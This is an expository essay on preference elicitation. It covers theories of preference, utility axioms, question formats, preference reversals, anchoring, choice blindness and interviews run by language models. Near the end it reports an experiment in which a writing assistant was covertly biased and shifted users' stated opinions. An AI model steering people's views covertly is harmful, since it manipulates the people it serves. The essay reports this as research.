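# Finding out what an agent actually prefers: elicitation, consistency and unfamiliar cases

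## What an agent's actual preferences are

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy and how they vote. Decision theorists use them to define rational choice, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies that person's preferences. Preference elicitation means gathering evidence about an agent's preferences by asking it questions or offering it choices. This is difficult because people often misreport their preferences and sometimes have none to report.

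An engineer named Nadia has job offers from a hospital, a bank and a university in another city. She tells her friends she would rather work at the hospital than at the bank, but on the day of the deadline she signs with the bank. When a friend asks how the university compares with the bank, she says she doesn't know. Whether her preference is what she said, what she did, or something she hasn't formed yet depends on what a preference is, and researchers who study preferences disagree about that.

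### Desire, choice, value and welfare

A desire has a single object, while a preference compares at least two. Nadia can badly want the hospital job and also badly want the bank job, but neither desire determines which job she ranks higher. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from psychology, though its own definition of preference is looser and covers any mental process that produces liking or disliking.

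A choice is something she does, at a particular time, from the options she thinks she has. A preference, on most philosophers' view, is a state of mind that helps to explain the choice. (Some economists deny that there is any such gap.)

A person's judgement of value can also differ from their preference. Nadia may believe that hospital work is a better use of anyone's life and still rank the bank first for herself. A preference always belongs to somebody, whereas the claim that X is better than Y can be about X and Y alone.

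Of the concepts related to preference, welfare causes the most confusion, since economists often treat getting what one prefers as being better off. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) gives a counterexample. Abigail can consistently prefer that the Republicans regain the Senate while being rightly convinced that the result will make no difference to her own interests. Similarly, if Nadia took the bank job to pay off her brother's debts, she may have got exactly what she preferred and be worse off as a result.

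### Three readings of "actual preference"

On the choice reading, Nadia prefers the bank, because she took it when she could have had the hospital. Economists call this revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938. He wanted to get rid of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006), and with them all reference to mental states.

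There is a good case for this reading. Anyone can observe a choice, and Nadia has to live with what she chooses, but not with what she says to friends. An economist can forecast how many engineers will accept bank jobs at a given salary without examining their psychology. The reading also extends easily to agents that may have no minds. Hausman rejects it, but he grants Francesco Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, so a mental account of preference is an account of human preference only.

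It is difficult to infer preferences from choices because choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Hausman borrows from Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but falsely believes it is closed, so the two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Likewise, if Nadia skimmed an email from the hospital and mistook it for a rejection, her signature at the bank is no evidence of how she ranks the hospital and the bank.

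Johanna Thoma, a defender of revealed preference, replies that we should describe the options as the agent sees them. On that description, Tony chose from a menu that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about it. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent then no longer count as making the same choice, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour what they chose. To learn what Tony believed, the observer must already assume something about what Tony wants, if only that he means to tell the truth when asked. Hausman's answer seems right, and it defeats the hope of doing without mental states. But it does not refute Thoma's more modest claim that economists often have no need to examine them.

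People have preferences over things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election or which lottery ticket comes up. Someone who defines preferences in terms of choices can appeal to what the agent would choose if she could. But a disposition to choose an option if she came to believe it was available is already very close to what others mean by a mental preference.

On the mental reading, preferences are rankings in the agent's mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. In the best worked out version, Hausman argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they are rankings that influence choice, and comparative because they rank one alternative against another. "Subjective" means that they rank the alternatives as the agent understands them, so her beliefs about a job affect where she ranks it. "Total" means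 that, apart from her beliefs and constraints, they take in everything she finds relevant to the choice, such as salary, duty, vanity and her brother's debts.

That last word departs from ordinary speech. People say "I'd prefer the hospital, but I have to think of my family", as though concern for family competed with preference. On Hausman's account, the ranking already includes family, and the sentence reports only a partial ranking, based on how much Nadia would enjoy the work. What she told her friends may then be consistent with what she signed. The mental reading is attractive because it can explain behaviour. "She chose the bank because she preferred it" is informative if the same preference might have led to a different choice under different beliefs, but it explains nothing if preferring is just choosing.

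On Hausman's account, a total ranking may rest on a whim or on ignorance, and may not hold up once the agent thinks harder. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference like Hausman's. He also reads Hausman as committing economists to the view that people form a complete ranking by weighing up countless partial ones. Hausman replies that nobody could do this, and that complete rankings are an idealisation that is reasonable when the alternatives are few and familiar.

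However, if everything that influences Nadia, other than her beliefs and constraints, works through her preferences, then a moment of panic at the deadline affects her preference ranking too, even though many people would want to call the resulting choice a mistake.

The idealised reading allows for mistakes by using the ranking Nadia would have under better conditions instead of the one she has. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes "ideally considered preferences" as those a person would have after thorough deliberation with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Suppose Nadia ranks the bank first only because she misread its salary offer as twice the actual figure. A friend who wanted to help her would not treat that ranking as final, and neither would Nadia once she saw the correct figure.

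No simple procedure leads from a person's present preferences and circumstances to the preferences she would have after ideal consideration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out. Someone also has to choose which conditions count as ideal. Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing calm, full information and time to ponder expresses a meta-preference, that is, a preference about which preferences should count. Some people feel that they learn what they really want when they are stirred up, and for them a test that requires calm is biased.

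The mental reading is the most useful of the three for finding out what an agent prefers. The choice reading leaves little to discover beyond the record of what Nadia did, and the idealised reading concerns a better-informed version of her whom nobody can interview. So "preference" on its own here means her own ranking, whether or not she has thought it through. Her words and choices are evidence of that ranking. What she would want under better conditions is called her "idealised preference".

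### Putting numbers on a ranking

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If Nadia did misread the email, she ranks the hospital above the bank and the bank above staying in her current job. (We can leave the university aside for now.) The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. This kind of utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle.

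Ordinal numbers, which only rank outcomes, can't be used to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10 instead of 5, since the agent's ranking would stay the same. The second gamble's average would then be 5, and it would look better than the first.

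Comparing gambles requires a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers matter as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw how to get one from preferences alone. If Nadia's current job has utility 0 and the hospital has utility 1, we can find the bank's utility by offering her a choice between the bank for certain and a lottery that yields the hospital with probability *p* and her current job otherwise. We vary *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.6, the bank has utility 0.6, three-fifths of the way from her current job to the hospital.

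The end points are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, the bank's 0.6 would have become 4 × 0.6 + 1 = 3.4. For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared between people. A colleague could give all the same answers as Nadia but see the hospital as merely the least bad option, while Nadia would be thrilled with it.

All this takes for granted that Nadia values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. That average is the lottery's expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. Write A ≼ B for "the agent finds B at least as good as A", A ~ B for indifference, and {*p*A, (1−*p*)B} for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries, and lotteries over lotteries reduce to simple ones by the ordinary rules of probability.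 There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options, if only by finding them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability *p* for which {*p*A, (1−*p*)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any *p* above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {*p*A, (1−*p*)C} ≼ {*p*B, (1−*p*)C}. Mixing the same third prize into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

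By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of *p*ₖ × *u*(Oₖ) over its possible outcomes Oₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of Oₖ. The function *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

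The proof follows the same steps as the interview with Nadia. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between has a matching lottery over the two extremes, as the bank had at 0.6. Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery without changing how good the whole is. Every lottery then reduces to some chance of the best outcome and some chance of the worst, and the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

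We can therefore use Nadia's one answer to work out other preferences without asking her about them. An even chance of the hospital or the bank has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A three-in-four chance of the hospital, with her current job otherwise, has 0.75. If she meets the axioms, she prefers the even chance. If somebody does ask and she picks the other lottery, either the 0.6 was wrong or her preferences break an axiom.

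None of this settles what Nadia should prefer. Hausman says that people who consistently sought their own pain and suffering could satisfy the basic ordering axioms as easily as people who pursued their own interests, and adding continuity and independence doesn't change that. The hospital gets the higher utility because Nadia already prefers it, so utility is not something she is trying to accumulate. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers bring two different questions to such theorems, how one ought to act and what actions reveal about the mind, and the mathematics alone answers neither. Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms has long been disputed, and real people certainly break them.

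### What "I don't know" can mean

That leaves the university, which Nadia could not rank against the bank. Her "I don't know" has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different next step.

An agent may have a preference without knowing it. For example, she may have turned down every job that meant moving house, and would see the pattern if someone pointed it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of gap uniquely resolvable, meaning that there is one right way to fill it, which observation, introspection or inference can find.

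Or she may not have formed a preference. She has never visited the university or thought much about it, and a week of enquiries could lead her to prefer either option, perhaps depending on whom she met first, so the gap is multiply resolvable. Questioning her will produce an answer, but the questioning may create the preference she reports, which psychologists call a constructed preference. There is often no reason to fill such gaps. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can take it without ranking the other four.

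It may also be indeterminate which option an agent prefers. Nadia has visited, learned all the facts and thought for a month, but she still cannot compare the freedom of one job with the security of the other. Few people could say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and more research would probably not help them.

Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish indeterminacy from indifference. If Nadia found the two jobs exactly equal, an extra $500 a year from the bank should make her prefer it, given that she prefers more money to less and her preferences are transitive. If she still can't choose between them, she was not indifferent. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she neither prefers one of these jobs to the other nor judges them equally good. Decision theorists can represent this with a set of utility functions instead of one. For example,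 every function in the set might assign the bank 0.6, while the value assigned to the university ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. All the functions rank the hospital above the bank, so that preference is determinate. Some rank the university above the bank and others rank it below. Under a rule due to Isaac Levi, she may choose any option that ranks highest on at least one function in the set, so if the university and the bank are her only options, she may take either.

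How serious a gap is depends on what "preference" means. On the choice reading, Nadia's preferences are always complete, because she will do something when the deadline arrives, and whatever she does is her preference. On the mental reading they can be incomplete, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. The three situations can look the same from outside, and a questionnaire with only two boxes will record a tick in all of them.

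Finding out what an agent prefers starts with asking her, then observing her choices, and then allowing for the mistakes and ignorance behind both. The results must next be tested for consistency, adjusted against her principles and extended to cases she has never met. It is worth asking whether to build a utility function or continue eliciting preferences only after these steps. The report then covers AI systems and how much any of these methods can establish.

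## Eliciting preferences by asking questions

A stated preference is one that an agent reports when asked. Decision analysts, economists and market researchers have several standard ways to elicit stated preferences, and most follow the same steps. The interviewer fixes the options and the features that matter, chooses a form of question, and turns the answers into numbers. The interviewer then asks one more question, whose answer the numbers should predict.

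Suppose Nadia is looking for another job after a year at the bank, and a careers adviser wants to find out what she prefers.

### Before the first question

The adviser first has to decide whether the answers will be used to predict a choice or to help someone choose well. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) draws this distinction. To predict what Nadia will sign, the adviser should question her in conditions like those in which she will sign, with the same deadline and brochures, because whatever influences her choice should also affect her answers. To help her choose well, the adviser should keep such influences out and make her face the trade-offs.

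The next things to establish are the options and their attributes, which are the features on which the options differ. Ralph Keeney's "value-focused thinking", which Carenini and Poole want AI researchers to adopt, starts with what a person values, whereas most people start with the available options and ask what is good about each. On this approach, someone who receives an unexpected job offer should first list what she values in a job, and only then compare the offer with her present job and others she might look for. Keeney also separates what a person fundamentally wants from what merely helps her get it. If Nadia wants a short commute only so that she can eat dinner with her family, a distant job with early hours might suit her just as well, but a questionnaire that recorded only travel time would miss this.

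Each attribute also needs a range. Suppose the jobs Nadia could realistically get pay $40,000 to $60,000 and have commutes of 20 to 80 minutes.

### Forms of question

The simplest question is which of two options the agent would rather have. Ten options make 45 pairs. A sorting procedure can rank the options with about 25 questions, but it relies on every answer, so one mistaken answer can put an option in the wrong place.

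People who face the same pair twice don't always answer the same way, and different people answer differently. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this variation into a scale. It gives each option a number *u* and sets the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

If the model assigns two options equal numbers, each is chosen half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Suppose that 75 of 100 engineers choose job A over job B, and 60 choose B over C. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 4.5 to 1 under the model. It therefore predicts that about 82 of the 100 would choose A over C, and the interviewer can test this by asking them to choose between the two.

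Pairwise comparison is the best choice when the options are hard to describe in numbers, such as essays or faces, and when there are many answers to pool. But its scale measures how reliably people pick one option over another, which can differ from how much they care. Nearly everyone would take a job at $60,000 over the same job at $59,900, so the model would put a large gap between two jobs that are almost equally good. (The same kind of formula reappears when the evidence is behaviour that includes mistakes.)

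In matching, the interviewer adjusts one option until the person finds it exactly as good as another. A single answer then gives a rate of exchange between two attributes. Matching suits one person with a few numerical attributes, but people find it hard to produce a number from nothing. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, therefore used a series of yes-or-no questions in their experiment on gambles. Their program asked a buyer whether she would pay £9, then £6, then £3, until she agreed, and then narrowed the gap in steps of 50p. They argue that "If the price was *x*, would you buy?" is easier to understand than "What is the highest price you would pay?" and less likely to make people bargain.

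The standard gamble is the lottery question from the previous section, in which Nadia was indifferent between the bank for certain and a 0.6 chance of the hospital. It is the right question to ask when the real decision involves risk. Health economists use it to value illnesses by asking a patient to choose between living with a condition and accepting a treatment that cures with probability *p* and otherwise kills. But many people put a special value on certainty. A patient who does will demand a very high *p* before giving up certain survival, which makes her condition look milder than she finds it. In 1986, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed reducing this bias by having people compare two lotteries, so that neither option is certain.

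Questions about money also give a seller a reason to exaggerate. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a remedy in 1964. The owner of an object states the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her stated price, she sells for the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps the object. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $6 to her. If she states $8 and the offer is $7, she keeps a ticket worth $6 when she could have had $7. If she states $4 and the offer is $5, she has to sell the ticket for less than it is worth to her. Stating $6 avoids both losses.

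The method works well for things an experimenter can hand over, but it does not work for jobs. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that when the object is itself a lottery, the argument for stating one's true price depends on the independence axiom. People who violate that axiom may do better by stating a different price.

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose among several options described by their attributes, which vary from one question to the next. The analyst usually assumes that each option has a score *V*, a weighted sum of its attributes, and that the probability of choosing it is e^*V* divided by the sum of e^*V* over all the options on offer. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options and calculates the scores from attributes. Suppose the weights are 0.25 for each extra $1,000 of annual pay and −0.05 for each minute of commuting. Avoiding a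 minute of commuting is then worth 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 thousand dollars, or $200 a year, a figure that no respondent had to name. Choice experiments suit questions with many attributes, and products or policies that do not exist yet, but they need many answers, and respondents often save effort by looking at only one or two attributes.

### Pay against commuting time

The adviser decides to use matching. One job pays $60,000 with an 80-minute commute. Another has a 20-minute commute, and the adviser lowers its pay until Nadia can't choose between the two, which happens at $48,000.

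To turn this into weights, score each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and assume for now that value rises in a straight line between them. Pay of $48,000 is two-fifths of the way from $40,000 to $60,000, so it scores 0.4. The first job has the best pay and the worst commute, and the second has a pay score of 0.4 and the best commute. Since Nadia is indifferent,

*w*(pay) × 1 + *w*(commute) × 0 = *w*(pay) × 0.4 + *w*(commute) × 1

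so *w*(commute) = 0.6 × *w*(pay). If the weights sum to 1, pay gets 0.625 and the commute gets 0.375. Both jobs then score 0.625.

A third job pays $52,000 with a 50-minute commute. Its pay scores 0.6 and its commute 0.5, so its total is 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.5625. The adviser predicts that Nadia will rank it below the other two, and can explain why without the weights. She was willing to give up $12,000 to save an hour, or $200 a minute. Compared with the first job, the third saves her 30 minutes, worth $6,000 to her, but pays $8,000 less.

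The adviser then asks Nadia. If she agrees that the third job is worse, her answer supports the model. If she prefers the third job, the adviser can work out what might have gone wrong. A small error in her matching answer would not explain it, because the third job would tie only if her true point of indifference were $44,000 instead of $48,000. The model's straight lines are more likely to be wrong. Perhaps she can read on the train for 50 minutes but finds anything longer unbearable. If the cut from 80 to 50 minutes gives her 70% of the benefit of the whole cut, the third job scores 0.375 + 0.375 × 0.7 = 0.6375, the highest of the three. The adviser can test this by asking whether she would value a cut from 80 to 50 minutes more than one from 50 to 20.

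A discrete choice experiment with the weights given earlier would give only a probability for each choice. The third job has *V* = 10.5 and the first has *V* = 11, so she would choose the third over the first about 38% of the time. One contrary answer would not be very surprising, so the adviser would need several before doubting the prediction.

The weight of 0.625 means that going from $40,000 to $60,000 matters more to Nadia than cutting her commute from 80 minutes to 20. It doesn't show that pay in general matters more to her than commuting, because the weight depends on the range. If the pay range had run up to $80,000, the same $200 a minute would have given pay a weight of about 0.77. This is why Carenini and Poole mention "swing weights", a technique that makes people consider the whole range before they weigh an attribute. Asking "How important is pay to you, out of ten?" leaves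 people to imagine the range.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

The procedure assumes that different forms of question measure the same thing. If they do, Nadia should rank two options the same way whether she chooses between them or prices them one at a time. Psychologists found in the late 1960s that people's rankings often differ between the two methods.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each pair of bets contained a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large one. The students first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. It was much rarer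 for students to choose the $ bet and then price the P bet higher.

Loomes and colleagues used a $ bet that offered a 19% chance of £18 and a P bet that offered an 81% chance of £4. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at £3 and the $ bet at £4.50. If her prices are honest, her answers imply a cycle of preferences: she finds the $ bet as good as £4.50, prefers £4.50 to £3, finds £3 as good as the P bet, and prefers the P bet to the $ bet.

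In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the Caltech economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that the students in the earlier experiments had too little at stake to think carefully, or had treated the pricing task as haggling. So they paid some students according to their decisions and gave others a flat fee, and they varied how they asked for prices. Students on the flat fee who chose a P bet put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time. Among those with money at stake, the figure was 70%. Students who chose the $ bet priced the P bet higher only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Lichtenstein and Slovic also repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who played for their own money, and found the same pattern.

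Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people price bets. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually too little, but she has no such starting point when choosing between two bets. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) supported a similar account, in which people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing because prices and payoffs are both in dollars. They estimated that overpricing of the $ bet accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and circular preferences for only about a tenth.

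This is encouraging for anyone designing questions, since it implies that most of the problem comes from one form of question. It suggests that an interviewer who wants a ranking should ask for choices and be wary of the prices people give for long shots. However, choices may still be distorted.

### Arbitrary numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students at MIT to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price. They showed the students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine, and asked whether they would buy each one at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, under a rule that could require them to pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered 57% to 107% more than those in the lower half, depending on the product. For the keyboard,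 the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, and the fifth with the lowest offered an average of $16.

The same students agreed almost unanimously that the better wine was worth more than the ordinary one, and the keyboard more than a trackball. The arbitrary number raised or lowered all of a student's valuations without changing their order, so checking whether the answers were consistent with each other would not reveal its influence.

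In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) found that even whether people gave an experience a positive or negative value depended on the question. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if paid $2. After learning that the reading would be free, 35% of the first group wanted to come, but only 8% of the second did.

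Other researchers have had trouble getting such large effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the 2003 experiments and found much weaker effects than the original. In an earlier study, *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) exposed 200 people to arbitrary prices of 5p, 25p or £1.25, then asked how much money they would need to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a sports drink. The arbitrary prices made no significant difference. He suspects that the form of question was responsible, because he asked people to accept or reject each of 30 possible prices, whereas Ariely and colleagues had asked for a number.

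A stray number can affect an answer, though the effect is often smaller than the famous figures suggest. Yes-or-no questions probably give some protection, but they don't remove the problem entirely, because the first price in any series is also a number the person did not choose. The interviewer can start some series high and others low and see whether the answers differ.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to swap it for the other one. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The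 rest explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, sometimes citing a feature that the face they had chosen lacked. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness.

A preference between two strangers' faces may be too slight to remember, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 volunteers to rate twelve statements, about moral principles or issues then in the news, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was permissible. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of the volunteers accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked. The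 same group found a similar effect before the Swedish election of 2010, when voters noticed at most 22% of the changes to their answers on party policies.

These experiments are weaker evidence against the existence of preferences than they seem. Some people may have noticed the change and been too polite to object, or assumed that they had misread the question, and people can hold an opinion without noticing that a form has been altered. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the faces experiment in France in 2013, but before people explained their choice, an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had made it. About 80% then detected the swap, compared with about a third without such help. Many people can therefore identify the reasons for their choice, but they usually don't unless someone helps them.

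Other results are harder to explain as inattention. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people saw the same pairs of faces again and were more likely to choose the one they had wrongly been given the first time. Believing they had chosen it, and giving reasons, had apparently changed their preferences.

As a safeguard, many surveys end by showing people a summary of their answers and asking them to confirm it. Loomes and colleagues did this after every price. If people often accept a summary that reverses their answers, their confirmation is weak evidence that the summary is correct. Asking Nadia about the $52,000 job is a better check, because she has to make a new comparison without being told what the model predicts.

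### Were the preferences there beforehand?

These results might lead someone to conclude that people construct most of their preferences over unfamiliar options from whatever is at hand, including the question's wording, the last number they saw and their own previous answer. Carenini and Poole borrow a comparison from the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade, who describe elicitation as more like architecture than archaeology. The interviewer helps to build a set of values rather than uncover an existing one, and aims to build it well.

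Plott drew the opposite conclusion and proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that people have coherent preferences that may not show in their early decisions. They make biased choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice and incentive, their choices come to reflect what they preferred all along. The reversals would then be mistakes caused by inexperience.

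Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when they behaved irrationally. He compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions and treated accurate sight as needing no explanation. This is a good objection to Plott's research strategy, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about the effects of practice.

Experiments with repeated markets can test that, and the first results supported Plott. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions in which the price was the second-best bid. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, bids generally agreed with choices, and one kind of reversal was no longer more common than the other. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, repeated as often, gave different results. List, in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market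 Anomalies?*, studied another anomaly, people's tendency to ask far more for something they own than they would pay to get it. He gave people market experience they would not otherwise have had, so that the comparison didn't depend on who had chosen to become a trader, and found that experience alone could remove the gap.

Loomes and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation for such results. In a selling auction of this type, the price comes from near the bottom of the range of asking prices. If people who are unsure what a bet is worth move their asking prices towards the last price they saw, those asking prices will fall. The $ bet's will fall furthest, since its large prize leaves more room for uncertainty about its value. Reversals will then become rarer even if nobody has discovered anything about their own preferences. Cox and Grether had themselves found that people's asking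 prices followed earlier market prices.

To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues ran auctions that took the price from the middle of the range. In 33 groups, 175 students bought and sold the two bets over six rounds, then chose between them. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the last round it was no longer significant for the traders who set the market price. But preference reversals persisted. With selling prices, 49 students made the usual reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one; by the sixth, the numbers were 42 and 19, a slightly higher total. With buying prices, the numbers went from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12.

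Even when answers settle, they may settle on different values for different people, for no good reason. Tufano's experiment with the vinegar drink tested this most directly. He divided his 200 people at random into 32 small markets. Each market had six rounds, and its own price was announced after each one. If people were discovering what they already preferred, the average answer should have stayed about equal across markets, because random assignment had made the groups alike. If they were adjusting their answers toward the announced price, people within a market should have come to agree with each other while the averages of different markets diverged. The averages did diverge, and the market someone was in explained 17% of the variation in answers in the first round and 57% in the sixth.

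Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, complicate both accounts. They found little sign that people followed prices, but a strong tendency to bid less after a bad result. The usual reversal disappeared after a moderate amount of practice, and the opposite reversal appeared after more. An experimenter who stopped after the moderate amount would have concluded that people had found their true preferences.

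These experiments count against Plott's hypothesis as a general claim. Practice removes some anomalies, and people who have bought and sold something for years probably have a settled idea of what it is worth to them. But stable answers alone don't show that anyone has discovered a preference. A better test is whether people who started from different numbers, wordings or earlier prices reach the same answers. The conditions Plott relied on hardly exist for choices like Nadia's, because few people change jobs often enough to learn from it.

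Kahneman later suggested another test, in an email exchange that Sugden published. The test is to show a person two of her own conflicting answers and see whether she regards one as more truly hers. In his example, people who imagine losing a theatre ticket on the way to a play often say they would not buy another, though they would still buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. When he and Amos Tversky informally put both questions to people, those who heard the ticket question first often changed their minds after the cash question and decided to buy, while those who heard the cash question first stuck to buying. People seemed to trust the answer that treated the ticket as money. In other cases people saw the conflict and had no idea which answer to keep, and Kahneman concluded that they had no true preference there. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about which answer is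 truly theirs are much more stable than the answers themselves. This can be tested by asking them again on another day.

### Interviews by language models

All the standard forms require the interviewer to choose the attributes in advance. A language model can instead hold an open conversation and follow up on whatever the person mentions. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tried this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 questioned people for a few minutes on topics such as what they liked to read or when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, then predicted their answers to new cases. Its predictions from the interviews were generally at least as good as those from instructions people had written themselves, and people often found the interviews less effort than writing instructions. The interviews also brought up considerations that participants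 had not thought of beforehand.

Longer interviews can predict much of how a person will answer survey questions. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model that answered survey questions in that person's place. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

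Researchers are now working on which questions to ask and in what order. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to do this from user profiles. The method generates questions whose answers are in a user's profile, removes the answers one at a time, and trains the model to recover them by asking, so that it learns to start with broad questions and narrow down. This is archaeology in Payne's sense, because the profile is complete before the questioning begins. The model never trains on someone who, like Nadia with the university, hasn't yet formed the preference in question.

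*From Weights to Words* (2026) turns what a statistical model has inferred about someone's preferences into ordinary, editable sentences. To get candidate sentences, it has a language model imagine a large, varied group of people choosing between two options and list short reasons for picking each. The reasons must apply beyond that pair, so "People who enjoy parodies of Sparta" is too specific. For Nadia's jobs, one might be "People who want to be home on weekday evenings". Nadia could correct such a sentence much more easily than a weight of 0.375. But it could also give her a reason she didn't have before, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that she might accept and even defend it.

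A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues provides direct evidence of this danger. They asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant secretly set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. A model that suggests answers during an interview could do the same without anyone intending it.

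A conversation can also give a misleading picture of what people do. In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of interviews that its model Claude held with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work. Of these, 65% described AI mainly as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a nearly even split, 47% to 49%. The difference does not prove that anyone misdescribed their use of AI, because the interviews and the records covered different groups of people, and many users may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends.

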